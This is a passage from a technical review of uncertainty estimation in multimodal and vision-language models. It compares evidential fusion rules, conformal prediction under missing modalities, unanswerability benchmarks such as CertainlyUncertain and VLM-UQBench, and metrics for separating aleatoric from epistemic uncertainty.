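- Cumulative fusion adds the evidence.
- Belief averaging averages it.
- Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs, discards the part where the modalities support different classes, and rescales the rest.
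- Discounted belief fusion, which Bezirganyan and colleagues propose, first moves belief from conflicting modalities into uncertainty and then averages.

For two classes and two modalities that each have an uncertainty of 0.05 and put all their evidence on one class, the fused uncertainties are:

| Rule | Modalities agree | Modalities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative fusion | 0.026 | 0.026 |
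| Belief averaging | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.0025 | 0.026 |
| Discounted belief fusion | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Bezirganyan and colleagues prove that the fused uncertainty under belief averaging is the harmonic mean of the modalities' separate uncertainties. This mean does not depend on which classes each modality supports, so conflict between modalities cannot raise the fused uncertainty. RCML, the evidential baseline for LUMA, uses this rule. Its averaging is also defined for only two modalities at a time, so with three the result depends on the order in which they are combined. Evidence of 3, 5 and 10 for a class gives 7 in that order and 5.25 in reverse, whereas averaging all three at once gives 6.

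Dempster's rule gives a fused uncertainty of 0.026, which is lower than either modality's own even though the two conflict. The conflict does affect the fused class probabilities, which are (0.5, 0.5) and so have maximum entropy. A benchmark will therefore show that the rule responds to conflict if it scores the entropy, but not if it scores only the fused uncertainty.

### Zadeh's example

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who published it in 1979. One source gives a belief of 0.99 to class 1 and 0.01 to class 3. Another gives 0.99 to class 2 and 0.01 to class 3. Neither has any uncertainty. Bezirganyan and colleagues compare the results, using a setting λ that controls how strongly conflict reduces belief:

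| Rule | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cumulative fusion or belief averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Discounted belief fusion, λ = 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Discounted belief fusion, λ = 3 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.003 | 0.69 |

Dempster's rule assigns full belief to class 3, even though both sources give it very little, because it is the only class to which both give any belief. According to *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), the result is the same for any positive beliefs the sources give to class 3.

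The same reasoning correctly identified the fox, and it is sound if the zero beliefs are justified. But the result is extremely sensitive to those zeros. If each source gives the other's top class a belief of 0.001 instead of zero, the fused belief in class 3 drops from 1 to 0.05. *DSmT* objects that Haenni's earlier defence of the rule solves a modified example and leaves the original unexplained, and the same could be said of this calculation. For neural networks, though, the modified example is the relevant one, because a network with finite evidence never has zero uncertainty.

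*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) guarantees this by capping the evidence from each modality at 1,000 units. It also proves that Dempster's rule approaches the correct Bayesian answer as uncertainty approaches zero, if the classes are equally common, each modality is calibrated, and the modalities are independent given the class. Because LUMA matches modalities by class, its ordinary samples meet the independence condition, but deliberately mismatched pairs violate it.

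Discounting can lose the sources' agreement that a class is unlikely. An uncertainty of 0.99 spread evenly over three classes gives class 3 a probability of 0.33, although both sources put it at 0.01. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* describes a rule by Dubois and Prade that preserves this agreement. In a version of the example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, their rule gives 0.81 to "class 1 or class 2" without choosing between them.

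*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* also rejects discounting as an ad hoc fix applied after a problem appears. Bezirganyan and colleagues partly answer this objection by applying one formula to every sample, but the engineer still chooses λ, and changing λ alone moves the uncertainty between 0.69 and 0.99.

### An experiment with swapped modalities

To test discounted fusion, Bezirganyan and colleagues trained models on five multi-view datasets and created conflict in the test set by replacing one view of each sample with a view from another class. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The AUROCs show how well fused uncertainty separates conflicting samples from clean ones, and the accuracies are for discounted fusion:

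| Dataset | Views | AUROC, Dempster | AUROC, averaging | AUROC, discounted | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 99.3% | 61.5% |
| HandWritten | 6 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| PIE | 3 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| CUB | 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 89.3% | 52.3% |
| Scene15 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 73.1% | 57.8% |

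Caltech101 and CUB are easier here than their names suggest, because the experiment used only ten classes from each.

Discounted fusion did very well on Caltech101 but hardly better than guessing on CUB and Scene15, because the views differed in how uncertain they were before fusion. Both views were confident on Caltech101, all were uncertain on Scene15, and only one of the two was confident on CUB. The degree of conflict between two views with uncertainties u₁ and u₂ cannot exceed (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂). This limit is 0.09 when both uncertainties are 0.7 and 0.095 when they are 0.05 and 0.9, so even a complete contradiction causes almost no discounting in these cases.

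A further test supports this explanation but complicates the comparison, because the methods also differed in how they produced evidence. The discounted models used an exponential function, while the older methods used softplus, which grows slowly and leaves uncertainties high. With softplus, the AUROC of discounted fusion on PIE fell from 0.71 to 0.34, about the same as for averaging. Averaging did not improve with the exponential function, so the gain required both changes. A benchmark therefore has to report each modality's uncertainty before fusion. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the fusion rule failed to account for a conflict or that the separate networks' outputs never showed one.

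The older methods scored 0.35 and 0.36 on PIE, so they were usually more certain about conflicting samples than about unaltered ones. Under averaging, the fused uncertainty depends only on the uncertainty of each view, so the replacement views were probably more confident than the ones they replaced. If so, the swap changed the confidence of individual views as well as whether the views matched.

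On HandWritten, accuracy did not fall at all. Five of the six views still showed the right digit, so a model would have been justified in staying confident, but it would then have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. If each view has an uncertainty of 0.05 and the swapped view has a degree of conflict of 0.8 with each of the others, discounting raises the fused uncertainty from 0.05 to about 0.84, although the answers are right 97.6 per cent of the time. The AUROC measures how well a method detects conflict, which is useful for finding faulty sensors, but not whether its uncertainty about the label is right.

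### Conflict as a separate score

Conflict between modalities can be reported as a separate number instead of being assigned to another type of uncertainty. Usama and Jung do this for emotion recognition, where a cheerful sentence in an angry voice may be sarcasm rather than a fault. They fuse speech and text with Dempster's rule, and their measure of conflict is the amount of belief that the rule discards.

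The conflict score was tested on 300 utterances from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, each labelled for how much the words and voice disagreed. The score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with these labels, compared with 0.34 for a network trained to predict the model's errors. This suggests that the conflict score reflects more than the chance of a mistake.

However, the score also responds to ambiguity. If speech and text each divide 38 units of evidence equally between the same two emotions, they agree perfectly, but the conflict score is 0.45. The degree of conflict would be zero, which is correct. Some of the errors the score finds may therefore be ambiguous utterances on which speech and text agree.

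Their comparison of fusion rules is inconsistent as described. They say they kept each modality's beliefs fixed, changed only the rule, and found Dempster's rule the most accurate, at 84.3 per cent. But their conflict score depends only on the beliefs before fusion, so it should have been the same for every rule. The reported averages range from 0.126 for Dempster's rule to 0.182 for Yager's, which assigns all conflict to uncertainty. Either the beliefs differed or the researchers computed conflict in another way. The human labels are better evidence because they do not depend on this comparison.

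### When a modality is missing

If the reserve's microphone fails, aleatoric uncertainty rises on average by the amount of information the sound would have added to the photograph for a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty depends on training. A model often trained without sound should do about as well as a good image-only model. If the model always had sound in training, the missing input is unfamiliar and its epistemic uncertainty should rise too. In either case, the audio branch has no evidence and should output an uncertainty of 1.

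*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter test, in which confidence should never increase when a modality is removed. Across five datasets and two kinds of model, between 3 and 44 per cent of test samples broke this rule. The paper justifies the rule on the grounds that more modalities carry at least as much information about the label, but that is true on average, and the rule applies to single samples. When a reliable recording contradicts a clear photograph, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example, removing the recording should make a good model more confident.

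A violation rate of zero would therefore be a bad sign on such data. Ma and colleagues also added a training penalty for each violation, which cut the rate from 39 to 15 per cent on one set of face images. The lower rate could reflect better calibration, but the penalty also discourages a model from lowering its confidence when modalities really conflict.

Usama and Jung's fused uncertainty rose, as it should, when a modality was missing. It increased from 0.142 to 0.385 without audio and to 0.468 without text, while accuracy fell from 84.3 per cent to 71.2 and 65.3 per cent respectively. They call this uncertainty epistemic, but more training utterances would not recover information that only the missing audio contained, so at least part of the true increase in uncertainty is aleatoric.

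### Conformal prediction for every subset

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent, but it does not separate the types of uncertainty. The engineer scores how badly the correct label fits each held-out sample and finds the threshold that 90 per cent of the scores do not exceed. At test time, the set includes every label that scores no higher than the threshold. The guarantee requires test samples to resemble the held-out ones, which they no longer do if a modality disappears.

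Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, sets a separate threshold for each subset of modalities. The tests include AV-MNIST, CMU-MOSEI (sentiment in videos of people speaking) and UR-FUNNY (humour in recorded talks). The table shows how often the sets contained the correct label, with a target of 0.90:

| Dataset | Thresholds | All modalities | Some missing |
|---|---|---|---|
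| AV-MNIST | One | 0.893 | 0.667 |
| AV-MNIST | One per subset | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| CMU-MOSEI | One | 0.879 | 0.943 |
| CMU-MOSEI | One per subset | 0.886 | 0.896 |
| UR-FUNNY | One | 0.902 | 0.951 |
| UR-FUNNY | One per subset | 0.907 | 0.901 |

Separate thresholds clearly work, at a price. On AV-MNIST the average set grew from 1.79 digits to 5.65, out of a possible ten.

The single threshold covered only 74.2 per cent of AV-MNIST samples, but part of this shortfall probably comes from the mixture of subsets Moayedikia fitted it to, rather than from using one threshold. If that mixture had matched the test data, the threshold would have covered about 90 per cent of samples overall, with too many in some subsets and too few in others. The held-out samples used for fitting probably included a larger share of complete samples than the test data.

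The model's evidential uncertainty is less convincing than its coverage. On CMU-MOSEI, text alone and all three modalities both reached 45.3 per cent accuracy, but uncertainty was 0.242 with text alone and 0.173 with all three. Sound and video may still have helped, because extra modalities can sharpen the probabilities without changing the top answer, and each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. But Dempster's rule lowers uncertainty whenever a modality adds evidence for the same class, even if that evidence is redundant, so the drop does not prove that sound and video added new information.

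Each subset of modalities needs about 100 held-out samples for a stable threshold, so the seven non-empty subsets of three modalities need about 700. A benchmark designer can produce these samples by deleting modalities at random, but real faults may not be random. If the reserve's microphone fails mostly in the rain, the photographs without sound will also be darker and blurrier, and thresholds set using random deletions may be too low.

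Separate thresholds for each subset also don't account for conflict, because a mismatched pair has all its modalities present and gets the same threshold as a matched one. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) addresses this for regression by adjusting the width of the predicted range according to how much the modalities disagree. In one illustration, the range narrowed by 11 per cent when they agreed and widened by 16 per cent when they conflicted. A classification benchmark could test for the same behaviour by reporting coverage and set size separately for matched and mismatched samples within each subset.

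## Testing vision-language models whose training data is fixed

Most of the controls described so far require the tester to train the model. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words, has usually already been trained on a vast dataset when the tester gets it. The tester can't relabel that data, halve it or remove a class such as foxes, and often can't find out whether it included the test photographs. Fine-tuning would restore some control, as in tests of image classifiers, but it would also change the model being tested.

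A second difficulty is that the models answer in free text. "A fox" and "It looks like a red fox" mean the same thing, while "I can't tell from this photo" names no class. A common remedy is semantic entropy, for which the tester samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers mean "fox" and three mean "badger", the entropy is 0.611 nats, however the answers are worded. But all ten answers come from one network, so their spread reflects only total uncertainty.

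### Pairs that differ in one respect

Testers can still control the input, so the main substitute for controlled training is a contrasting pair, two inputs that are the same except for one change that should make the question harder or impossible to answer. Comparing scores within each pair removes the effect of differences between items. Suppose blurring raises a model's uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.4 on an easy photograph and from 1.0 to 1.2 on a hard one. The score rises in both pairs, but the AUROC between blurred and clean photographs is only 0.75, because the blurred easy photograph still scores below the clean hard one.

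Pairs can raise aleatoric uncertainty by removing information from the input, but they can't directly control epistemic uncertainty because they don't change what the model has learned.

The change must also leave no other clue. If a designer erases an animal from a photograph, the editing may leave traces that a model can notice. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, avoid this by generating videos with a physics simulator. In 1,404 pairs, one version has a definite answer and the other does not, because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before the dice settle, or the question itself has no answer. They score each model by

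accuracy on answerable items × max(0, share of unanswerable items declined − share of answerable items declined)

A model scores zero if it always declines or never declines. The best of 16 models scored 0.292 when the prompt did not mention declining, and the best score rose to 0.568 when the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. With that instruction, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 88.9 per cent of the hidden-outcome items, up from 21.9 per cent. A test that infers uncertainty from a model's answers therefore partly measures whether the prompt invited the model to express it. Information about whether an item was answerable was often present inside the network anyway. A simple classifier using the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B separated answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91.

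Results also depend on whether the question or the video is changed. Among the videos with unpredictable outcomes, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 54.6 per cent of the impossible questions but only 6.5 per cent of the ordinary questions about videos that stopped too early. A benchmark that changed only the questions would have made the model look far more cautious than it was. For this reason, *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) changes either the question or the video on the same items. It also uses natural gaps, where the video shows the scene but not the answer. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) uses pairs in which the change alters which physical experiment a model should run next. Six open models often made the same choice for both halves of a pair, a weakness that was not visible in their average scores.

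### CertainlyUncertain

Chandu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a large scale in *Certainly Uncertain*. Their dataset, CertainlyUncertain, has roughly 178,000 questions about images, half of them unanswerable, in five categories. The examples below are invented, and the last column shows how the test for epistemic uncertainty in a classifier applies to each.

| Category | Unanswerable question about a trail camera photograph | Their label | Would more training settle the answer? |
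|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Who installed this camera? | Epistemic | Only if the fact is in the training data |
| Complexity | How many leaves are on the ground? | Epistemic | Perhaps, if the picture is sharp enough |
| Extraneous | What is the fox carrying? (after someone erased the fox) | Epistemic | No |
| Temporal | Where will the fox go next? | Aleatoric | No |
| Ambiguity | What is that one doing? (with two foxes in view) | Aleatoric | No |

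For the "extraneous" category, one model outlines the object a question is about, and another removes it and fills the gap with plausible background. For the other four categories, the picture stays the same, and GPT-4 writes one answerable and one unanswerable question from a detailed caption.

This pipeline makes mistakes, and a researcher who checked 6,000 test samples made by erasing objects discarded about 1,200, for example because the object was still visible. The team also tried erasing irrelevant objects, which leaves the question answerable. This made little difference to performance, so they left such images out of the dataset. Every edited image is therefore paired with the answer "I don't know", and a model fine-tuned on the data could learn to detect signs of editing.

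Their metric, confidence-weighted accuracy, adds the model's confidence to the score if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. (A partly right answer earns half.) The confidence comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct and reading off the probability of "yes". The metric punishes confident mistakes, but it does not reward calibration. If a model is right with probability q and reports confidence c, its expected score is

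qc − (1 − q)c = c(2q − 1)

At q = 0.7, a model scores 0.28 if it reports a confidence of 0.7 and 0.40 if it overstates its confidence as 1. Whenever a model is more likely to be right than wrong, it scores highest by reporting full confidence. Chandu and colleagues found that the metric rose as calibration error fell across their models, but this may not hold for a model trained to maximize the metric.

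The 2024 version of *Certainly Uncertain* gives these results, in per cent, for models of that time:

| Model | Accuracy, "epistemic" | Accuracy, "aleatoric" | Accuracy, all | Confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.7 | 51.5 | 47.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 71.1 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4V (500 questions) | 78.6 | 61.3 | 71.7 | – |
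| Qwen-VL-Chat, fine-tuned on the dataset | 76.7 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 49.4 |

A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score about 50 per cent, slightly more than LLaVA-1.5-7B. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of answerable questions, fell from 73.0 to 69.8 per cent. Mixing in ordinary training data eliminated this drop.

### Whether missing information is epistemic

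Chandu and colleagues call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge or complete information. The definition used for classifiers holds the inputs fixed. Under that definition, the uncertainty about the erased fox is aleatoric, because no amount of training will reveal what it was carrying.

When a question asks what the fox was carrying and the picture clearly shows no fox, "there is no fox in the picture" is correct, but it answers a different question. What the fox was carrying stays uncertain, though a model can learn to recognize whether such a question has an answer. The same is true of the temporal and ambiguous questions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 18.0 points on the "aleatoric" questions and by only 12.5 on the "epistemic" ones. If the labels tracked what training can reduce, one would expect the larger gain on the "epistemic" questions.

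Also, the correct response to both kinds of unanswerable question is "I don't know", so a model with a single uncertainty estimate could get full marks. CertainlyUncertain is a useful test of whether models decline to answer when they should, but it does not test whether they can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### VLM-UQBench and its two metrics

VLM-UQBench avoids the disputed two-way split and labels uncertainty by where it arises. Wang and colleagues started from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Five annotators had already marked why people's answers to each question might differ. The team turned these votes into four sets and had three experts remove doubtful items:

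| Set | Items | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 150 | At most one vote for poor image quality, and few for problems with the question |
| Image | 150 | At least four votes for poor image quality |
| Text | 150 | At least three votes for an invalid or subjective question |
| Cross-modal | 122 | All five votes for an ambiguous question, or all five for an answer absent from the image |

The first test is how well an uncertainty score separates each of the other sets from the clean one. Semantic entropy usually did best on the models with downloadable weights. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its AUROC was 0.85 for image, 0.89 for text and 0.80 for cross-modal uncertainty. Cross-modal uncertainty had the lowest AUROC on eight of the nine models, though on two of those eight the margin was under 0.015, well within sampling error. The cross-modal set is also narrower than its name suggests, because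 113 of its 122 items have an ambiguous question and only nine have a picture that lacks the evidence.

The second test pairs each clean item with a version that Wang and colleagues altered in one of 15 ways, such as blurring the image, misspelling the question or masking the part of the picture that the question is about. The Uncertainty Reflection Rate is the share of pairs in which the altered item gets a higher uncertainty score than the clean one. Because sampled scores vary even when the input does not, the team compared this rate with a noise level, measured by splitting the answers to the same clean input into two halves and comparing their scores. The noise level was 0.45 to 0.48 across the four main models, which is below 0.5 because ties count as no rise.

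Each combination of model, dataset and type of change is one setting. The rate exceeded the noise level in 117 of 168 visual settings, 61 of 120 textual ones and 16 of 40 cross-modal ones. The cross-modal result may be due more to the changes than to the scores. GPT-4o rewrote the questions for two of the three cross-modal changes, and nobody checked that the new questions were ambiguous or unanswerable. The rate exceeded the noise level in only four of the 16 settings with rewritten questions, compared with 12 of the 24 where the image was masked.

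A stricter experiment supports this reading. It uses CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, each with a full description. If a scene contains a yellow metal cube and a metal sphere, changing "What shape is the yellow metal object?" to "What shape is the metal object?" makes the question definitely ambiguous. Such changes raised the rate on Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.28 more than edits that kept the answer unique. Some of the rise may come from answers that list both objects, a sensible response to an ambiguous question that need not reflect any doubt about the scene.

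Wang and colleagues also checked that not every edit changes the scores. Slight cropping, light compression and faithful paraphrases left the rate within 0.02 of the noise level.

Their other metric, the Hallucination Consistency Coefficient, is the correlation between the change in uncertainty and whether the alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one. An uncertainty score can rise on nearly every blurred image and still do badly on this metric if it rises as much when the answer stays right as when it becomes wrong. The coefficient was significantly above zero in only 693 of 1,902 settings. Ranking pairs of original and altered inputs by the rise in uncertainty detected the new mistakes with a median AUROC of 0.60, while using the uncertainty of the altered input alone reached 0.69. This is mildly good news for practical use, where a system has no clean copy of a blurred photograph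 to compare it with.

### The answer-length confound

A score can detect degraded images simply because it tracks answer length. Wang and colleagues used the number of words in each answer, which is not an estimate of uncertainty, to separate degraded images from clean ones. They then measured how well the best sampling-based score did with length held constant, once by comparing only answers of equal length and once by subtracting the trend with length found in clean answers. They kept the lower of the two results.

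| Model | Semantic entropy | Length alone | Best score, length controlled | Refusals, degraded / clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 71% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 46% / 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 51% / 1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 8% / 1% |

Gemma refuses to answer questions about most of the degraded images, and its refusals differ in length from its ordinary answers, so response length can be used to detect degraded images. Adding an uncertainty score to a classifier that used only length improved Gemma's AUROC by just 0.01. For InternVL, which rarely refuses, length is no better than guessing, but the uncertainty scores work well.

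The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer. With the full length, Gemini 3.1 Pro's controlled figure rises from 0.51 to 0.66. Gemma refused less often when asked for a short phrase, and the best uncertainty score then reached 0.88, compared with 0.82 for length. Text uncertainty was more robust, and its best score stayed above 0.70 on all nine models after the control.

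*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem in text-only tests. If an uncertainty score and the method for marking answers are both biased by length, the AUROC is wrong in a consistent direction, and more data will not fix it. The confound in VLM-UQBench's detection test comes instead from the link between bad images and refusals, because that test does not mark answers as right or wrong.

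Refusals can be a useful signal of uncertainty as well as a nuisance, since declining to read an illegible label is the right response. Semantic entropy can miss this signal. If all ten sampled answers are refusals with the same meaning, the entropy is zero, whereas a clean photograph that gets eight answers of "blue" and two of "green" scores 0.50 nats. Controlling for answer length shows what a score adds beyond length, but it also discards part of the real signal. A benchmark should report the refusal rate and the length-only AUROC next to every score, so that readers can see whether refusals, answer length or the score itself accounts for the result.

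### Detecting a source without identifying it

Wang and colleagues note that VLM-UQBench tests responses to aleatoric uncertainty from the image, the question or their mismatch, but not epistemic uncertainty, and that it compares each source only with clean inputs. A user who sees a semantic entropy of 1.2 nats may learn that something is wrong, but not whether to retake the photograph or rephrase the question. To test whether a model can distinguish these cases, a designer would need separate scores for the image and the question, and would check that blurring the image raises only the image score.

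One method in the study, Dropout Decoding, does report two numbers. It reads a probability distribution over words at each position in the image. It uses the average entropy of these distributions as aleatoric uncertainty and their average divergence from the overall mean as epistemic uncertainty. This is the entropy decomposition with image positions in place of ensemble members, so the "epistemic" part measures disagreement between parts of a picture rather than between plausible models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this part had AUROCs of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.35 for image, text and cross-modal uncertainty, so it was usually lower for the uncertain items. A likely reason, at least for the images, is that positions in a sharp photograph show different things, such as a fox and a tree, while positions in a blurred one all look alike.

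The benchmark is also small. Each set has 122 to 150 items, so the AUROCs have margins of error of 0.04 to 0.07, too wide to rank methods with similar scores. All the VizWiz items come from its public training split, which may have been in the models' training data.

### Audio and video

VLM-UQBench covers only still images. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, propose a score that works for any type of input, because it uses only the model's own answers and internal features. It samples k answers and computes

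V = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (α/k) Σ(1 − pᵢ)

Each row of Φ is a unit vector that represents the meaning of one answer. The determinant measures the volume the vectors span. For two answers, it is close to 0 if they mean the same thing and close to 1 if their vectors are at right angles. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. In the second term, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to answer i. The average of 1 − pᵢ estimates the chance that two sampled answers differ, which is 0.18 if the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The weight α balances the two terms.

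Lau and colleagues measured how well UMPIRE's score separates wrong answers from right ones. Its average AUROC over five image datasets was 0.80, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. On video, its lead was larger, at 0.81 to 0.73. On two sets of questions about speech, the two methods were practically equal, at 0.895 to 0.891 and 0.812 to 0.810. Each type of input had its own model, so a gap between audio and video could come from the models rather than the modality.

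UMPIRE gives one number for total uncertainty, which depends on how much the model's answers vary. If a model always mistakes the spoken word "fox" for "box", its answers agree and have high probabilities, so the score is low. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such consistent mistakes. They also tested whether the score depends on the image by corrupting or removing it while keeping the answers fixed. The score's AUROC fell, as expected, but they ran this test only on images.

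Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, ran a comparable test on audio, with four models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Without the recording, accuracy fell from 57.7 to 39.9 per cent, and the average entropy of ten sampled answers rose from 0.54 to 0.67 nats. Entropy should rise, but by more than this. A calibrated model with 39.9 per cent accuracy must have an average entropy of at least 0.94 nats, and ten samples would underestimate that by only about 0.1. The models were therefore overconfident without the recordings. Their uncertainty was also a poorer guide to which answers were wrong, with AUROCs about 0.10 lower on average.

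The same study found a flaw in AQUA-Bench, which includes questions that the recording can't answer but always puts the option to decline last. Audio Flamingo 3 correctly chose that option 19.7 per cent of the time when it was last and 54.5 per cent when it came earlier, so much of the model's apparent overconfidence was a bias against the last option.

Studies have thus tested audio models on missing recordings and unanswerable questions, and *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds a test on made-up sounds. None of these studies has an equivalent of VLM-UQBench's four sets, with human labels that separate a poor recording from a poor question and from a mismatch between the two. They also don't raise background noise in steps on the same recording to see whether uncertainty rises too, which LUMA's software could do. Removing a recording is a much cruder change, because a model can learn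 to recognize silence without learning how much the noise of a passing lorry hides. Tests with spoken or free-form text answers would also need a length-only baseline, since answers saying that the model can't make out the words will produce the same confound as Gemma's refusals.

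## Scoring whether the estimates are separate

Two uncertainty estimates can each rise when they should and still be copies of one number. If a classifier reported its total uncertainty as both "aleatoric" and "epistemic", both figures would rise when the labels got noisier or training data was scarce. The nature reserve could not use them to decide whether to take another picture or collect more lynx photographs for training.

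### Correlation as a sign of failure

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori judged separation mostly by eye. They plotted the aleatoric and epistemic estimates along a noisy curve. They also inspected predictions for five faces from FER+, a set of faces each labelled with an emotion by ten people, choosing the five on which the labellers disagreed most. They concluded that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, but that learning one kind affects the estimate of the other, even though aleatoric uncertainty should not depend on the model. Flipout, a method that learns a distribution for each weight and samples from it, gave zero epistemic uncertainty for every face they inspected.

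Mucsányi and colleagues replaced inspection with a number. Twelve of their 19 methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, which the entropy decomposition can split. The rank correlation between the two resulting estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. They argue as follows that this shows failure:

1. Estimates of different things should rank the images differently.
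2. Some agreement is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and models have therefore learned less about them.
3. The unavoidable part is much smaller than 0.78, so the decomposition must be at fault.

To support the last step, they correlated the entropy of human labels with the spread of each method's predictions, and found correlations of at most 0.45. They also found a pair of estimates, the entropy of an ordinary network and a Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of only 0.15.

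The 0.45 figure may be too low, because noise in the human labels weakens any correlation with them. Suppose the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties have a correlation of 0.8, but the measured label entropy has a correlation of only 0.6 with the true aleatoric uncertainty. If the errors are independent, even a perfect epistemic estimate would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the label entropy.

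The figure also depends on what counts as epistemic. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) measure epistemic uncertainty as regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10H, they found a correlation of 0.87 between regret and aleatoric uncertainty calculated from human votes. Mucsányi and colleagues' figure for CIFAR-10, using the same human votes, was at most 0.39. They counted only the spread between predictions as epistemic, whereas regret includes mistakes that all the members share.

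### Changing one kind and watching both

De Jong and colleagues reject the use of correlation altogether. Their argument has five steps:

1. A valid estimate follows its own true uncertainty.
2. In some datasets the two true uncertainties rise and fall together.
3. Valid estimates will then be correlated too.
4. A model that reports its total uncertainty twice also gives correlated estimates.
5. So a correlation cannot distinguish a good pair from a bad one.

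This shows that some correlation between the estimates is compatible with success, but not how much. If the true correlation between the targets is 0.45, each estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with its own target, and the errors are independent, the expected correlation between the estimates is 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.36. A measured correlation of 0.9 would then suggest that the estimates are not separate. If the true correlation is 0.87, the expected correlation rises to 0.70, and a measured 0.9 would be much weaker evidence of failure.

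Wizgall and colleagues use synthetic targets, so they can calculate the true correlation and subtract it from the correlation between the estimates. They call the difference excess entanglement. For a deep ensemble, the estimates had a correlation of 0.36. The excess was −0.07 when they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of plausible answers, and +0.10 when they also counted the predictor's own error. With the narrower definition, they conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported. All their tasks are regression on tabular data, so this conclusion may not hold for ImageNet. Low entanglement also doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since two columns of independent random numbers would be uncorrelated too.

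De Jong and colleagues avoid needing the true correlation by changing one kind of uncertainty and watching both estimates. They set two requirements:

- Consistency: each estimate rises with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to track.
- Orthogonality: each estimate stays still when only the other kind changes.

They prove that, for estimates that are linear in the two true uncertainties, a pair is separate if and only if it is both consistent and orthogonal. A pair that reports total uncertainty twice is consistent but not orthogonal, so it would pass a test of consistency alone.

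Two experiments test the requirements. The first changes epistemic uncertainty by training on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the data, with more passes through the smaller sets so that every model gets a similar number of updates. The second changes aleatoric uncertainty by swapping the labels of 0 to 100 per cent of the samples in steps of ten points. Both experiments use the error rate as a proxy for the true uncertainty.

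The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) combines the results. Let a and e be the average aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Let ρ be an estimate's Pearson correlation with the error rate, with a subscript D for the data-size experiment and L for the label-noise experiment:

UDE = ( |ρ_L(a) − 1| + |ρ_D(e) − 1| + |ρ_D(a)| + |ρ_L(e)| ) / 4

The first two terms measure failures of consistency, and the last two measure failures of orthogonality. A perfect score is 0. If a model's total uncertainty tracks the error rate perfectly and the model uses it for both estimates, all four correlations are 1 and the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Estimates unrelated to anything would have correlations near 0 over many settings, so they would also score about (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The score therefore cannot distinguish a useful but unseparated estimate from a useless one, though its four terms can.

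### Three ensembles and Flipout

The table gives the four terms for three ensembles that use the entropy decomposition. The last row is the reference point just calculated.

| Model | Aleatoric, label noise | Epistemic, data size | Aleatoric, data size | Epistemic, label noise | UDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from scratch | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.947 | 0.015 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.073 | 0.042 | 0.902 | 0.312 | 0.332 |
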